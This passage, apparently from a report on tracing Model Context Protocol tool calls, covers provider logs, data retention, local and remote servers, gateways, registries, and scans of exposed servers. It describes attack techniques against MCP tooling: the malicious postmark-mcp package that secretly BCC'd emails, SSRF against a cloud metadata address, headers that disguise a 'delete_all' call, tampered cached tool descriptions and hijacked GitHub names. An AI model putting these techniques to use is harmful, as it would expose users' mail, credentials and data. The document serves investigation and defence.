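| Provider's cloud service as the client | Yes, from the server | Yes, as its client sent them | Yes | Yes | No, only the server's reply |
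| Open-weight or cloud-resold model | No | No | No | No | No |

In the third row, the provider may receive data that the developer's application does not. The result block in Anthropic's documentation has a `content` field but no `structuredContent` field, so data that the server put only in `structuredContent` might reach Anthropic's client but not the application.

The provider has better evidence about a tool call when it runs the client. It knows that the call was sent, which it can't tell from a plain `tool_use` block, and it gets the server's reply before any other company's code could shorten it.

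The client cannot observe a tool's effects directly because its connection ends at the server, which uses separate connections to reach databases and mail systems. If Anthropic had run the client in the archive example, it would still have received no notice of the nine emails. Its client could call a second tool to check the records, but that answer would come from the same server.

A provider has first-hand knowledge of one kind of effect, the disclosure of information to the server in its own client's arguments. It doesn't know where the server sent that information afterwards. Under OpenAI's terms for customers who need their data kept in Europe, its commitment likewise ends when data goes to the MCP server, and the customer has to check what happens from there. This changes only if the provider also operates the server, as OpenAI does with its documentation search.

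### How long the provider keeps it

A provider may no longer have a tool result it received. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. The Responses API also stores response data for at least 30 days unless the developer turns storage off. The Agents API keeps its data until the customer deletes it.

Anthropic's terms for its API are less consistent. *How long do you store my organization's data?* sets a 30-day limit for deleting inputs and outputs, with exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy and services where the customer controls storage. According to its developer documentation, Anthropic doesn't retain conversation content by default except for Covered Models. An investigator should ask for the records within 30 days, but there may be none.

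Under a zero data retention agreement, the provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and responses after answering. OpenAI's remote MCP tool is compatible with such an agreement. Anthropic excludes its MCP connector from these agreements and retains the connector's tool definitions and results under its standard policy. If a company with this agreement replaced its own client with Anthropic's connector, Anthropic would therefore keep records it didn't keep before, even if the model and server stayed the same.

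How long consumer chats are kept depends more on the user's actions. When a user deletes a conversation, it disappears from their history immediately and from Anthropic's storage systems within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

None of these retention periods binds the server operator, who might delete a log the same day or keep it for ten years. If an investigation starts six weeks after a tool call, the server's log may be the only remaining copy of a reply that the provider once held in full.

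## Where the server runs: the user's machine or the network

The server operator may hold the last surviving record of a tool call, but an investigator first has to find out which machine the server ran on. The transport is the first clue. Over stdio, the host starts the server, normally on the same machine. Over Streamable HTTP, the client sends messages to a web address, and the server could be running on the host's machine, on an office computer or in a data centre abroad.

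### A server that the host starts

In the Slack example, Claude Desktop launches the Slack server as a child process, meaning a program that another program starts and can shut down. Operating systems give each process three standard channels for text. The Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) chapter assigns them as follows:

- **Standard input:** the client writes its requests here, one message per line.
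- **Standard output:** the server writes its replies and notifications here, and nothing else.
- **Standard error:** the server can write log entries here in any form its author likes.

The client can save the server's standard error output, pass it on or ignore it. An investigator should look for a saved copy, because it may contain more than the tool result did. For example, a log file on the user's machine could contain "posted to #general and #sales" even though the model received only "Message posted".

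The company's network equipment can record the connection the server opens to Slack, but not the messages between client and server, because those stay inside the machine.

A local server usually stops when the host does. The client closes the server's input, waits for it to exit and kills it if it doesn't, so the process that handled a call has often gone by the time anyone investigates. If the server crashes during a call, the client should restart it and can resend the request, but this risks repeating the call's effects, just as resending after a broken HTTP connection does.

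#### Permissions and credentials

Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design* that a local server runs under the user's identity, with access to the user's files and to the environment variables of the process that launched it. Environment variables are named values that a program receives when it starts, and they often include passwords. The host can pass on fewer variables, but the server can still open any file the user can unless something else restricts it. For example, MCP does not prevent a Slack server from reading the user's tax returns, even though the server has no need for them.

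A stdio server's access to outside services depends on the credentials it is given. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) chapter sets out a sign-in procedure for HTTP connections only, and recommends that stdio servers take credentials from their environment. Whoever installed the Slack server probably put a Slack token there. If that token belongs to a shared bot account, Slack's records will show the bot as the sender, even though the process ran under the employee's account on her laptop.

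#### Reading a configuration entry

Configuration files vary in layout, but many resemble this invented example:

```json
{"mcpServers": {
  "slack": {
    "command": "npx",
    "args": ["-y", "example-slack-server@1.4.2"],
    "env": {"SLACK_TOKEN": "..."}},
  "crm": {
    "url": "https://crm.example.com/mcp"}}}
```

The names `slack` and `crm` are only labels, and the user could have called the first one `calendar`. The fields underneath determine what happens.

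`command` names the program the host will start. Here it is `npx`, which fetches a package from npm, a public catalogue of JavaScript software, and runs it. For Python packages the usual equivalent is `uvx`. The server itself is therefore specified in `args`, the list of words the host passes to the command. `-y` tells `npx` to install the package without asking, and `@1.4.2` fixes the version. If the entry has no version number, an investigator can't tell from it which code ran last month, because the package's author may have published several versions since.

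`env` lists the server's environment variables. Their names suggest which outside services the server can use, and their values may identify the account. An investigator who copies this file probably also copies live passwords.

The `crm` entry has a `url` and no `command`, so the host starts nothing and sends its messages to that address.

#### What a container changes

A container is a package that holds a program along with the files it needs and runs it apart from the rest of the machine. The host can launch one as its child process. According to agentndx, a website about MCP servers, the exchange over standard input and output stays the same. The entry might look like this:

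```json
"reports": {
  "command": "docker",
  "args": ["run", "-i", "--rm",
           "-v", "/Users/ana/reports:/data:ro",
           "example/report-server:2.1"]}
```

The `-v` option shares Ana's reports folder with the container, and `ro` makes it read-only, so the server can't change her reports. By default, the server can't open her other files, and it receives her environment variables only if the entry passes them in.

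By default, the container can still use the network, so this server could upload every report in the folder without breaking the read-only rule. The `--rm` option deletes the container when it stops, along with any logs the server wrote inside it.

### A server at a web address

The sales manager's assistant reaches the archive server over Streamable HTTP. The client sends each message as a separate HTTP POST, the type of web request that browsers use to submit forms. With its headers, the earlier tool call looks like this under the 2026-07-28 revision:

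```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: crm.example.com
Content-Type: application/json
Accept: application/json, text/event-stream
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
Mcp-Name: archive_records

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 2, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "archive_records",
   "arguments": {"inactive_since": "2019-12-31"},
   "_meta": {
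     "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
     "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}}}}
```

The lines above the gap are HTTP headers, and the JSON below it is the body. The protocol version, method and tool name appear in both. The Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) chapter requires the server to reject the request with error `-32020` if a header doesn't match the body. Some older documents give that code as `-32001`, which matters when searching logs.

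#### Authorization

If the server uses MCP's authorization scheme, the client must send an access token in the `Authorization` header of every request. The scheme is optional, so a request without this header may be normal.

A server that uses the scheme must check that the token was meant for it and must not pass the client's token on to another service. The archive server therefore needs a separate credential to reach the storage company. The storage company's log will record the account behind that credential, probably the IT department's and not the sales manager's.

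#### The reply

The server can return a single JSON message or a stream. A stream lets it send progress updates, such as "200 of 412 records", before the result.

If the client closes the stream early, the server must treat that as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical. The server's author decides whether to undo finished work. The archive job might stop after 200 records, and the client would get no result for those 200 because the server must not send anything more about a cancelled request.

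#### Several machines behind one address

The protocol is stateless, so a load balancer (a program that distributes requests among copies of a server) can send each request to a different machine. Google, which co-founded the working group on MCP transports, pressed for this design so that its servers could handle millions of simultaneous queries.

The web address therefore doesn't identify the machine that handled the call. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives a sample configuration that sends calls marked with a European region to one internal server and all other calls to another. Both kinds of call use the same public address and path, so a client can't even tell from the address which country the server is in.

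One action can also leave log entries on two machines. Suppose the archive server had asked for confirmation before archiving 412 records. It would return `input_required`, and the client would collect the manager's answer and send the call again under a new identifier. A different copy of the server could receive this second request. The logs would then contain two `tools/call` entries for `archive_records`, although only the second call archived anything.

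A web address can also point to the user's own computer, as `http://localhost:3000/mcp` does when the client runs there. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends that local HTTP servers accept connections only from the same machine, and it requires all Streamable HTTP servers to check the `Origin` header, which browsers use to identify the website a request came from. Without these protections, a malicious web page open in the user's browser could call local tools from the user's own computer.

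### What a gateway can read

Companies often place a gateway between clients and servers to direct, limit or block requests. How much the gateway can read depends mainly on whether it decrypts the traffic, because HTTPS encrypts the headers as well as the body.

| Equipment | What it can read |
| --- | --- |
| Forwards encrypted traffic | Network addresses, times, amounts of data and usually the server's domain name |
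| Decrypts traffic and reads headers | Also the method, the tool's name, the protocol version, the access token and any arguments copied into headers |
| Decrypts traffic and reads bodies | Also every argument and the complete tool result |

A gateway that decrypts the headers could read the body as well.

According to Körbächer, before the July revision a gateway had to search the body of each message to enforce a rule such as "no more than 10 `execute_sql` calls per tenant per minute", so most companies he had seen never wrote such rules. The gateway can now match a header instead. A call it blocks never reaches the server, although the model provider's records may still show the model's request.

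#### Arguments in headers

A gateway that inspects only headers can read an argument only if the server's author marked it with `x-mcp-header` in the tool's definition. If the archive server's author had marked the date this way, the client would have had to add a header such as `Mcp-Param-Inactive-Since: 2019-12-31`. Authors can mark text, whole numbers and true-or-false values, but not lists.

The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced these headers advises developers against marking passwords or personal data for inclusion in them, since load balancers, proxies and logging systems can read the values. The headers can still expose private information. When a client asks to read a file that a server offers, `Mcp-Name` holds the file's address, so logged headers may include a filename like `redundancies-march.docx`.

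Clients encode any value that a header can't carry as plain text. The encoded text begins with `=?base64?`, and anyone can decode it. Körbächer points out that a rule or log search looking for "São Paulo" would miss the encoded version.

#### When the headers can mislead

The requirement to reject requests whose headers don't match the body applies from the 2026-07-28 revision. A client that declares an older version could therefore send `Mcp-Name: search` above a body that calls `delete_all`, and the server might run the deletion. The specification recommends that gateways that use these headers to enforce rules refuse requests that declare an older version or none. If a gateway doesn't log the version, its log is a less reliable record of which tool ran.

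A gateway can also answer some requests itself. Servers can mark their tool lists as `public`, which allows shared equipment to store them and give them to many clients. A user may then approve a tool based on a description that the server has already replaced. Körbächer worries about deliberate tampering, because an altered description stored this way would reach every client until the stored copy expired.

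### Servers on the open internet

Padilla, an independent security researcher, searched for MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. A program called Petrel gathered possible addresses from eleven sources, including certificate records, software catalogues, MCP directories and internet scanning services. It then tried to open an MCP connection to each address and counted those that responded correctly.

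| Date of scan | Addresses tried | Servers confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 July | Not recorded | 72 |
| 18 July | 3,485 | 140 |
| 21 July | 3,948 | 464 |
| 24 July | 4,110 | 296 |

Padilla had 640 servers after removing duplicates. A second program, Corvus, tested 414 of them by examining their tool definitions and sending inputs designed to expose faults without doing damage. Padilla reviewed the stronger findings by hand and filed 68 vulnerability reports, 19 of which were public when he wrote the study.

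#### How open they were

Padilla's headline figure is that 380 of the 414 tested servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, the basis of MCP's authorization scheme. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or an API key, so this figure doesn't show how many servers anyone could use. Padilla counted the servers that offered tools without any credential only in the 21 July scan, and found 106 out of 464 (about 23%).

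The 91.8% figure probably also overstates how rare OAuth is. Petrel excluded servers from the later tests if they responded with an authentication error, and those servers are the most likely to use OAuth.

Padilla also counted 687 tools that seemed to let callers run operating system commands without authentication. He identified them largely from their names (such as `run_command`), descriptions and parameters, so some may do less than they appear to. Even so, some servers clearly accept calls without authentication. A `tools/call` entry in such a server's log doesn't show that an AI application was involved, because anyone able to send the server a web request could have made the call.

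#### How quickly they disappeared

Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July, 193 didn't respond as MCP servers three days later. Padilla attributes this 41.6% loss mostly to temporary deployments. Inconsistent scanning may explain some of it, because the number of confirmed servers more than tripled between 18 and 21 July, which is hard to explain by new servers alone. A server on a developer's laptop that was asleep during the last scan would also have counted as missing. Still, an investigator should save whatever a server's address returns on the day it is found, because the server may be gone within days.

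The study has other limits. One person did all the manual checks, and the work needs replication. The scans ended four days before the current revision came out. They used the old `initialize` handshake, which a server that supports only the new revision wouldn't complete. The study didn't cover local stdio servers because internet scans can't reach them.

#### The split between local and remote servers

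No reliable figure exists for the share of servers that run locally. In a 2026 count by agentndx, 82% of servers used stdio and 18% used HTTP, while in other published counts the stdio share was closer to two thirds.

Even an accurate count of published servers would be a poor measure of use, because a local package that runs on 10,000 laptops counts once, as does a remote server with 10,000 users. Public lists also omit servers that companies build for themselves, and The Pragmatic Engineer, a software industry newsletter, reports that internal use of MCP servers outpaces public use. The configuration file is better evidence than these percentages of whether a particular server was local.

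Remote servers often run on rented machines. Nordic APIs' *10 Interesting MCP Statistics* reports that the hosting companies Vercel, Railway and Render together account for 9% of MCP servers, compared with 2.4% of the web addresses for traditional APIs. An address ending in `vercel.app` identifies the hosting company but may not name the server's operator, who is the customer renting the space.

### Where the effect falls

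The transport describes only the connection between client and server. A tool's effects can fall somewhere else entirely.

#### A local server that calls a distant service

The Slack server runs on the employee's laptop, but deleting the server wouldn't delete the message it sent to Slack. A program that runs locally can still send data elsewhere, so "it runs locally" doesn't guarantee privacy, though people often mean it as reassurance.

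#### A local bridge to a remote server

Some hosts can start local servers but can't connect to a particular remote one. A bridge solves this by acting as a stdio server towards the host and as an HTTP client towards the remote server. The configuration entry might be:

```json
"invoices": {
  "command": "npx",
  "args": ["-y", "example-bridge", "https://invoices.example.com/mcp"]}
```

The host's records show a local process, but that process only forwards messages to `invoices.example.com`, where the tool runs. In this case, the reader can tell from the web address in `args`. A bridge could instead keep the address in an environment variable or in its own code, so checking `args` isn't always enough.

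Ordinary system programs can have the same effect. If the `command` is `ssh`, which opens a session on another computer, the host starts `ssh` on the laptop and the server runs on the other computer. A `docker` command can likewise start its container on another machine. In both cases, the client still exchanges lines of text through standard input and output.

#### A remote server that calls further companies

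The storage company that receives the archive server's copy of the data may rent its machines from one cloud provider and keep a backup with another. The company's contract might name these suppliers, but MCP gives the client no way to request information about them.

A tool that runs on a remote server can also change the user's own computer. Suppose a company manages its laptops through a remote service that offers MCP tools. If an employee asked her assistant to remove an old program, the call would go to a data centre, and the service would then delete the program from her laptop.

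#### Why the server's location still matters

The server's location determines which systems it can reach. One server in Padilla's study, epwforge, had a `fetch_url` tool that would request any web address. Padilla gave it an address that machines in Amazon's cloud use to get information about themselves, including temporary passwords. The address works only from inside such a machine, so the same call from a laptop at home would normally return nothing.

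The response took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. Padilla took the delay as confirmation that the server could reach the cloud's internal address and, by implication, its passwords. The delay suggests that the server tried to connect, but it's weaker evidence that any passwords were available, because a failed connection can also take a long time. The server's maintainer has since limited the tool to approved addresses.

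### Files that travel outside MCP

A tool may run on a different machine from the file it needs. A local server can open a file on the user's laptop and upload it, but a remote server can't read the laptop's disk, so developers have had to invent their own ways of getting files to it. *Exploring File Uploads and Downloads in MCP* (Delimarsky and St. Charles, 2026) explains how a draft extension would standardise file transfers.

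In their example, a user wants to save a 41 MB PDF with a tool called `save_to_folder`. The transfer would work as follows:

1. The server marks the file argument with `x-mcp-file` in the tool's definition. This tells the client to fill in that argument so that the model doesn't have to.
2. The host asks the user to approve the transfer. If no user is present, the policy set for the AI agent decides.
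3. The client sends a `tools/call` request with the file's name, type and size, but without its contents.
4. The server checks that the user may write to the folder and has enough space. It then returns `upload_required`, and it hasn't yet run the tool.
5. The client sends the file directly to storage and reports back to the server, which checks that the file has arrived.

The model doesn't have to read the file, but the model provider might still have its contents if, for example, the user attached the PDF to the conversation earlier.

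The server's log of these messages, or a gateway's record of every MCP message, would contain only the file's name, "Q3 report.pdf", and its size. The storage service, which may belong to another company, would hold the contents. Small files are an exception, because the client can include them in the tool call, up to a size limit that the server sets.

The draft also lets the client include a SHA-256 digest, a short code calculated from the file's contents. If a log contains the digest, an investigator can compare it with the digest of a stored file to check whether that is the file the client described. The digest is optional unless the tool's definition requires it.

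#### Status of the draft

As of 10 November 2026, the extension was still experimental. Delimarsky and St. Charles expected its details to change once developers tried it with real storage services, but they also expected a stable version before the end of the year, which seems optimistic with about seven weeks left. Extensions to MCP can be experimental, beta or stable, and the Model Context Protocol page on extensions lists the current stage of each official one.

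The specification for file uploads will probably be finished before the one for downloads, because the charter of the Model Context Protocol group working on them gives uploads priority. Support will remain optional for clients and servers. For now, an investigator who finds that a tool moved a file should assume that the developer used some other method and look for it in the server's code.

### Following a call to its effect

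An investigator can trace most deployments by starting at the host and moving outwards one connection at a time.

1. **Find the host's entry for the server.** A `command` means that the host starts a process on its own machine. If the host is a website's backend, that machine belongs to the company behind the website and not to the user. A `url` means that the client connects to an address.
2. **For a `command`, identify the program that does the work.** Look past launchers such as `npx` and `docker` to the package or container they start, and note its version. Check the arguments, environment variables and code for web addresses, in case the program is a bridge.
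3. **Check where a running local server connects.** The operating system can list its open connections. This shows which addresses the server is using now, although not what it sends over encrypted connections or where it connected last month.
4. **For a `url`, find out who operates the server.** If the address is `localhost`, look for the program on the same machine. Otherwise the domain name, the terms of service or an invoice may identify the operator. If the domain belongs to a hosting company, ask that company or the person who set up the connection who its customer is.
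5. **Ask the operator what happened behind the address.** The useful details are which machine handled the call, which version of the code it ran, which other services it contacted and which accounts it used.
6. **Repeat the last step for each of those services.** Stop at the system that holds the changed record, the sent message or the copied data, and check it there.

In the archive example, these steps lead from the assistant's configuration to `crm.example.com`, then to the IT department, and from there to the database, the mail system and the storage company. The investigator could learn that the storage company was involved only from the IT department's code or logs.

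An outsider with access only to the manager's laptop can read the configuration, the messages that the host saved and the server's address. She can't tell how many machines are behind that address or which companies they contact. A test call wouldn't answer either question, and it might archive more records.

She may still see some effects from outside. One of the nine account owners might forward the email he received, and its headers would probably show which mail system sent it. The copy at the storage company leaves no such trace on the laptop, so to find it she would need help from the IT department or the storage company, or a legal order requiring one of them to answer.

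## Who wrote the server: registries and what they verify

People often run MCP servers that strangers wrote. Suppose a shop owner wants Claude Desktop to send emails through her mail service. She searches a catalogue of MCP servers, finds one with the mail service's name, and copies a few lines of configuration into the application. The next time Claude Desktop starts, it runs `npx`, which downloads the package from npm and starts it under her user account. She now operates a server whose code she has never seen, and she has given it the key to her mail account.

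An investigator who wants to know who wrote this server would look first at its catalogue listing. How much the listing proves depends on what the catalogue's operators checked before accepting it.

### The official registry

A registry is a catalogue that lists servers and where to obtain or reach them. The MCP project runs one called the MCP Registry, which launched as a preview on 8 September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Its entries describe servers but don't contain their code, which stays in package catalogues such as npm or on the server operator's machines. The project's *Registry Charter* rules out hosting, distributing or executing server code, so no tool call runs in the MCP Registry.

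The registry's backers are Anthropic, GitHub, Microsoft and PulseMCP, a company that runs its own server directory. The charter names two leads, Tadas Antanavicius of PulseMCP and Radoslav Dimitrov of Stacklok, neither of whom works for a model provider.

As of 30 November 2026, the registry was still in preview, and the Model Context Protocol documentation warned that the registry's data might be reset. The April 2026 charter lists a finished version of the registry's programming interface as an idea with no target date.

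The registry accepts only servers that the public can install or reach. A server on a company's internal network won't appear in it, so a missing entry isn't suspicious.

### Reading a server.json entry

Publishers describe a server in a file called `server.json`. This invented example leaves out a line that identifies the file format:

```json
{
  "name": "com.example/mailer",
  "title": "Example Mailer",
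  "description": "Send emails and manage templates.",
  "version": "1.4.0",
  "packages": [{
    "registryType": "npm",
    "identifier": "@example/mailer-mcp",
    "version": "1.4.0",
    "transport": {"type": "stdio"}}],
  "remotes": [{
    "type": "streamable-http",
    "url": "https://mail.example.net/mcp"}]
}
```

`name` starts with a namespace that identifies the publisher. Here it is the domain `example.com` written backwards. A publisher who signs in with GitHub gets a namespace such as `io.github.alice`. The title and description are whatever the publisher chose to write.

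The `version` field identifies this edition of the entry. Model Context Protocol's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that nobody can edit the metadata of a published version, so the publisher has to submit a new version to change anything. An investigator can therefore look up what the entry contained on an earlier date.

The `packages` field lists software to install. A host that uses this field downloads `@example/mailer-mcp` from npm, starts it, and communicates with it over stdio, so the server normally runs on the same machine as the host.

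`remotes` lists addresses where a server is already running. A host that uses one installs nothing and sends its tool calls to `mail.example.net`. The address can contain a blank for the user to fill in, such as `{tenant_id}`, so two customers using the same entry may be calling different addresses.

An entry with only `packages` or only `remotes` shows which of these two arrangements its publisher intended. This entry has both, so it can't show where a particular user's calls ran, and the investigator has to check the host's configuration. *MCP Subregistry Server*, Anthropic's documentation for a list it runs, advises choosing the remote address when the client supports it.

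Entries that list both a package and a remote address aren't rare. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) downloaded the whole official registry in August 2026 and found packages in 73.1% of version records and remote addresses in 35.9%. These add up to 109%, so at least 9% of the records had both. The percentages count versions, which gives more weight to servers whose authors publish new versions often.

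### What the registry checks before it accepts an entry

The registry first checks that the publisher controls the namespace. There are three ways to prove it:

- **GitHub:** the publisher signs in to a GitHub account. To use an organisation's name, she must be one of its owners.
- **DNS:** the publisher adds a record containing a cryptographic key to the domain's public settings, then signs in with the matching private key.
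- **HTTP:** the publisher puts the same kind of record in a file on the domain's website.

Ordinary members of a GitHub organisation used to be able to publish under its name, so an old entry may come from someone who had no authority to speak for the organisation.

The next check depends on what the entry points to. If it points to a package, Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* usually requires a marker inside the package that repeats the server's name.

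| The entry points to | What the registry looks for |
| --- | --- |
| An npm package | An `mcpName` property in the package's `package.json` file |
| A PyPI or NuGet package | A line with `mcp-name:` in the package's README, possibly in a hidden comment |
| A container image | A label with the server's name |
| An MCPB file, a bundle ready to install | A digest of the file in the entry, which the registry doesn't compare with the file |
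| A remote address | No proof that the publisher controls it |

The markers stop a publisher from claiming someone else's package. If Alice lists Bob's npm package under her own name, the registry rejects the entry, because Bob's package doesn't contain her server's name. An MCPB file has no such marker. The client compares the file with the digest before installing it, which shows whether the file has changed but not who made it.

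#### The gap for remote addresses

The example entry belongs to whoever controls `example.com`, but the registry would accept it even though its remote address is on `example.net`. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the registry never verifies that a publisher controls the remote address, however the publisher proved control of the namespace. Several publishers can list the same address, and the documentation warns against treating a shared address as a sign of endorsement.

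Some guides, such as Lebedel's *The MCP Registry* (August 2026), say that a server named after a domain must also run on that domain or a subdomain of it. Lebedel gave this stricter rule as one reason his company, StackOne, had registered under its domain. The official documentation now contradicts him, though the rule may have changed since he wrote. An investigator should therefore check separately who owns the server's address, even when the server's name contains a familiar company's domain.

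### What a verified entry leaves open

A verified name shows that someone who controlled a GitHub account or domain published the entry. It doesn't show what the code does, because the registry leaves security scanning to package catalogues and other directories. The registry also doesn't list the server's tools. *Same Name, Different Server* found no tool definitions in any of the 72,606 version records, because the `server.json` format has no place for them. An investigator therefore can't use the registry to check whether a tool's description has changed since a user approved it.

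The registry entry doesn't identify the server operator. If a user installed the package, the operator is the user or her employer. If she connected to the remote address, the operator may be the publisher, a hosting customer or an unrelated company.

A server can also change while its registry entry stays the same. A company that hosts a remote server can replace its code without submitting a new version. A container's version tag can later point to a different image, but a publisher can prevent this by listing the image's digest instead.

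Control of a name can also pass to someone else. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, checked the links in four unofficial catalogues in mid-2025 and found 1,379 that no longer worked. For 212 of these, the GitHub account no longer existed and anyone could register its name. An attacker could have taken the name and put a new server at the listed address. Another 304 links led to accounts that had changed names, which left the old names open to the same attack.

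The study used data collected before the official registry existed, but names such as `io.github.alice` depend on the same GitHub accounts. Such a name shows who controlled the account when the entry was published, and someone else may control it now. A stolen registry token for a GitHub organisation can also be used to publish any server under that organisation's name.

### postmark-mcp, a server that turned harmful

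In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that an npm package called `postmark-mcp` was stealing email. Postmark is a service that companies use to send messages such as invoices and password resets. Its developers had written an MCP server and published the code on GitHub, but not on npm. Someone else copied the code and published it on npm under the same name.

The first 15 versions worked as users expected. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*, added one line of code that put an address at `giftshop.club` in the BCC field of every email. That address then received a copy of each message without the recipients knowing.

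Koi found the change with software that compares how successive versions of a package behave. The software flagged version 1.0.16, and Koi's researchers then read the code. They contacted the developer, who didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. Postmark confirmed that it was not involved with the package and told users to remove it and check their email logs.

Those logs matter because, as in the archive example, the tool result wouldn't have shown the extra recipient. The evidence was in the package's code and the mail system's records.

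The number of victims is uncertain. Koi, which sells protection against packages like this one, assumed that a fifth of the 1,500 weekly downloads led to active use, and so estimated that about 300 organisations were affected. ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency response team, reported 1,643 downloads before the package was removed.

The official registry's checks wouldn't have stopped this developer. He controlled the npm package, so he could have added the required marker and listed the package under his own GitHub name. He couldn't have used a namespace based on Postmark's domain, and a careful user might have noticed its absence. Version 1.0.16 would have gone through the same checks as the 15 harmless versions.

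A user's configuration file would show whether they were at risk. Li and Gao explain that an `npx` entry requesting the `latest` version fetches new releases automatically. A user with such an entry could have received the harmful version, while one whose entry specified 1.0.15 would have kept the harmless code.

### Who can remove an entry

Under *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, the official registry's maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that don't work, but leave up buggy servers and those with security vulnerabilities. The policy says to assume "minimal-to-no moderation", so an entry's presence in the registry doesn't show that anyone has reviewed it.

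Removal changes the entry's status to `deleted`, but its metadata usually stays available through the registry's API. An investigator may therefore still be able to read the entry for a server that no longer appears on any public list. The maintainers may erase the metadata in extreme cases, such as when it is unlawful.

The registry's FAQ says publishers can't remove their own entries, but Lebedel describes a command that lets a publisher mark one version or a whole server as deprecated or deleted. The command is probably newer than the FAQ answer.

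Other catalogues decide for themselves which servers to remove. Anthropic reserves the right to remove a server from its directory at any time and for any reason. A package catalogue such as npm can also delete the code, which prevents new installations. Neither step removes a server from a machine that already has it, so installed copies of `postmark-mcp` could keep forwarding email after the package had disappeared from npm.

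### Catalogues that copy, curate or host servers

The MCP project expects other catalogues to copy the official registry's entries, perhaps once an hour, and add information such as ratings or security scans. It doesn't intend host applications to read the official registry directly. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* calls a catalogue a subregistry if it also offers its data in the official format. Five catalogues may list the same server because they all copied one entry, so the extra listings add no evidence about its author.

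PulseMCP, Glama and MCP.so aim for wide coverage, while GitHub's list is more selective. GitHub's *How to find, install, and manage MCP servers* tells publishers to list a server in the official registry first and then email GitHub to ask for inclusion. Anthropic's directory requires publishers to maintain quality and security standards and to provide a way to report vulnerabilities.

Smithery also hosts servers, and Li and Gao found that MCP.so and MCP Store offered hosting too. Hosting is the difference between catalogues that matters most to an investigator, because when a user connects to an address that such a company hosts, the tool call runs on machines the company owns or rents, and the company may hold logs of it. A company that only lists servers has no part in the call.

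An organisation can also keep its own list to control which servers its staff use, or to add internal ones. San Francisco's city government publishes a list of 11 entries in the registry's format, covering products from companies such as GitHub, Figma and Atlassian. The version for all 11 is `latest`, so the list doesn't record which code the city approved.

Its Slack entry is named `com.slack/mcp-server`, but it points to an npm package under the MCP project's name. An organisation can use any names in its own list, where the official registry's namespace check doesn't apply.

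### How many servers there are

Published counts range from about 20,000 to several hundred thousand, mostly because they count different things.

| Date | Count | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| June–July 2025 | 67,057 | Servers from five MCP catalogues and npm (Li and Gao) |
| August 2026 | 21,643 | Servers in the official registry (*Same Name, Different Server*) |
| 20 August 2026 | Just over 23,700 | Servers in the official registry (Lebedel) |
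| October 2026 | 368,754 | Listings in 17 other catalogues, with repeats |
| October 2026 | 124,267 | Projects behind those listings, without repeats |

Li and Gao's figure is now mainly of historical interest. The two October figures come from Tang, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*. They gathered 414,733 listings, discarded those without a usable code repository, and merged those that linked to the same repository, which left about one project for every three listings. One Chinese catalogue, mcpmarket.cn, supplied 134,905 of the listings, more than the total number of projects that remained.

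The requirement for a code repository also affected the result. Only 2,906 of Smithery's 10,338 records remained, probably because many of its servers have no public code. Merging records by repository can also undercount servers, since one repository may contain dozens.

The official registry wasn't among the 17 catalogues. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, counted 24,135 servers in it, so about 24,000 is a reasonable figure for August 2026. The registry had added an average of roughly 1,900 servers a month since its launch, so different collection dates could explain much of the gap between the three August counts.

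Some published counts are unreliable. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) puts the total number of remote servers in the official registry at 29, while *Same Name, Different Server* found remote addresses in about 26,000 version records. Even allowing for many versions per server, the gap is large. The smaller figure may come from an early date or an incomplete download.

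#### Listed servers that don't run

Many listed servers don't work. Afsar picked 400 npm servers at random from the official registry and tried to start each one without repairing it. Only 48.8% completed the `initialize` handshake. Another 37.5% never started, and 13.3% failed because they needed credentials. Servers that support only the July revision would have failed too, but there were probably few of those by August.

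*My Credentials, Please* (2026) had more success, starting 86.3% of Python servers and 72.7% of Node.js (JavaScript) servers. However, it had first narrowed 21,097 catalogued servers to 7,222 by excluding remote services, archived projects and unavailable code. Afsar argues that this kind of selection makes the ecosystem look healthier than it is.

Counts of running servers vary just as widely. Padilla confirmed 640 in his own scans, but he cites a May 2026 estimate of more than 21,000 MCP-related addresses from Censys, an internet scanning company.

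### Whether a registry tells model providers what people use

The official registry has no record of which servers people run. A `server.json` entry has no field for users or installations, and anyone can read the registry without signing in. Most reads come from other catalogues, so the registry's access logs would mainly show those catalogues making their regular copies. The registry's documentation doesn't describe sending model providers any message about which servers are in use.

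Some catalogues measure popularity. Smithery publishes a use count for each server, and PulseMCP estimated 67 million downloads of local servers in April 2026, according to Nordic APIs. These totals don't show who used a server or which model requested the calls.

*MCP-Eco* (2026) searched public code on GitHub for configuration files containing `mcpServers` and matched their contents to known servers. This method can link a named project to a particular server, but only if the project's developers published their configuration.

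A model provider that runs a catalogue can see the requests that reach it. For example, Anthropic could see that someone had looked up a mail server in its list, but it couldn't tell from the lookup alone whether that person installed it. The shop owner could also have copied her configuration from a web page, in which case no registry would have received a request from her.

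## Why the protocol gives the model provider no role

MCP standardises the connection between a client and a server. A model provider has no part in that connection unless it runs one of the two programs, as Anthropic does with its connector. In the archive example, Anthropic's model generated the tool request, but no MCP message went to Anthropic or mentioned it.

### What the schema contains

The Model Context Protocol overview treats the schema, a file of type definitions, as the authority on every message. The schema defines messages only between a client and a server. They have no address field because each one goes to the program at the other end of the connection.

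The Model Context Protocol schema gives a `tools/call` request these parameters:

| Parameter | Contents |
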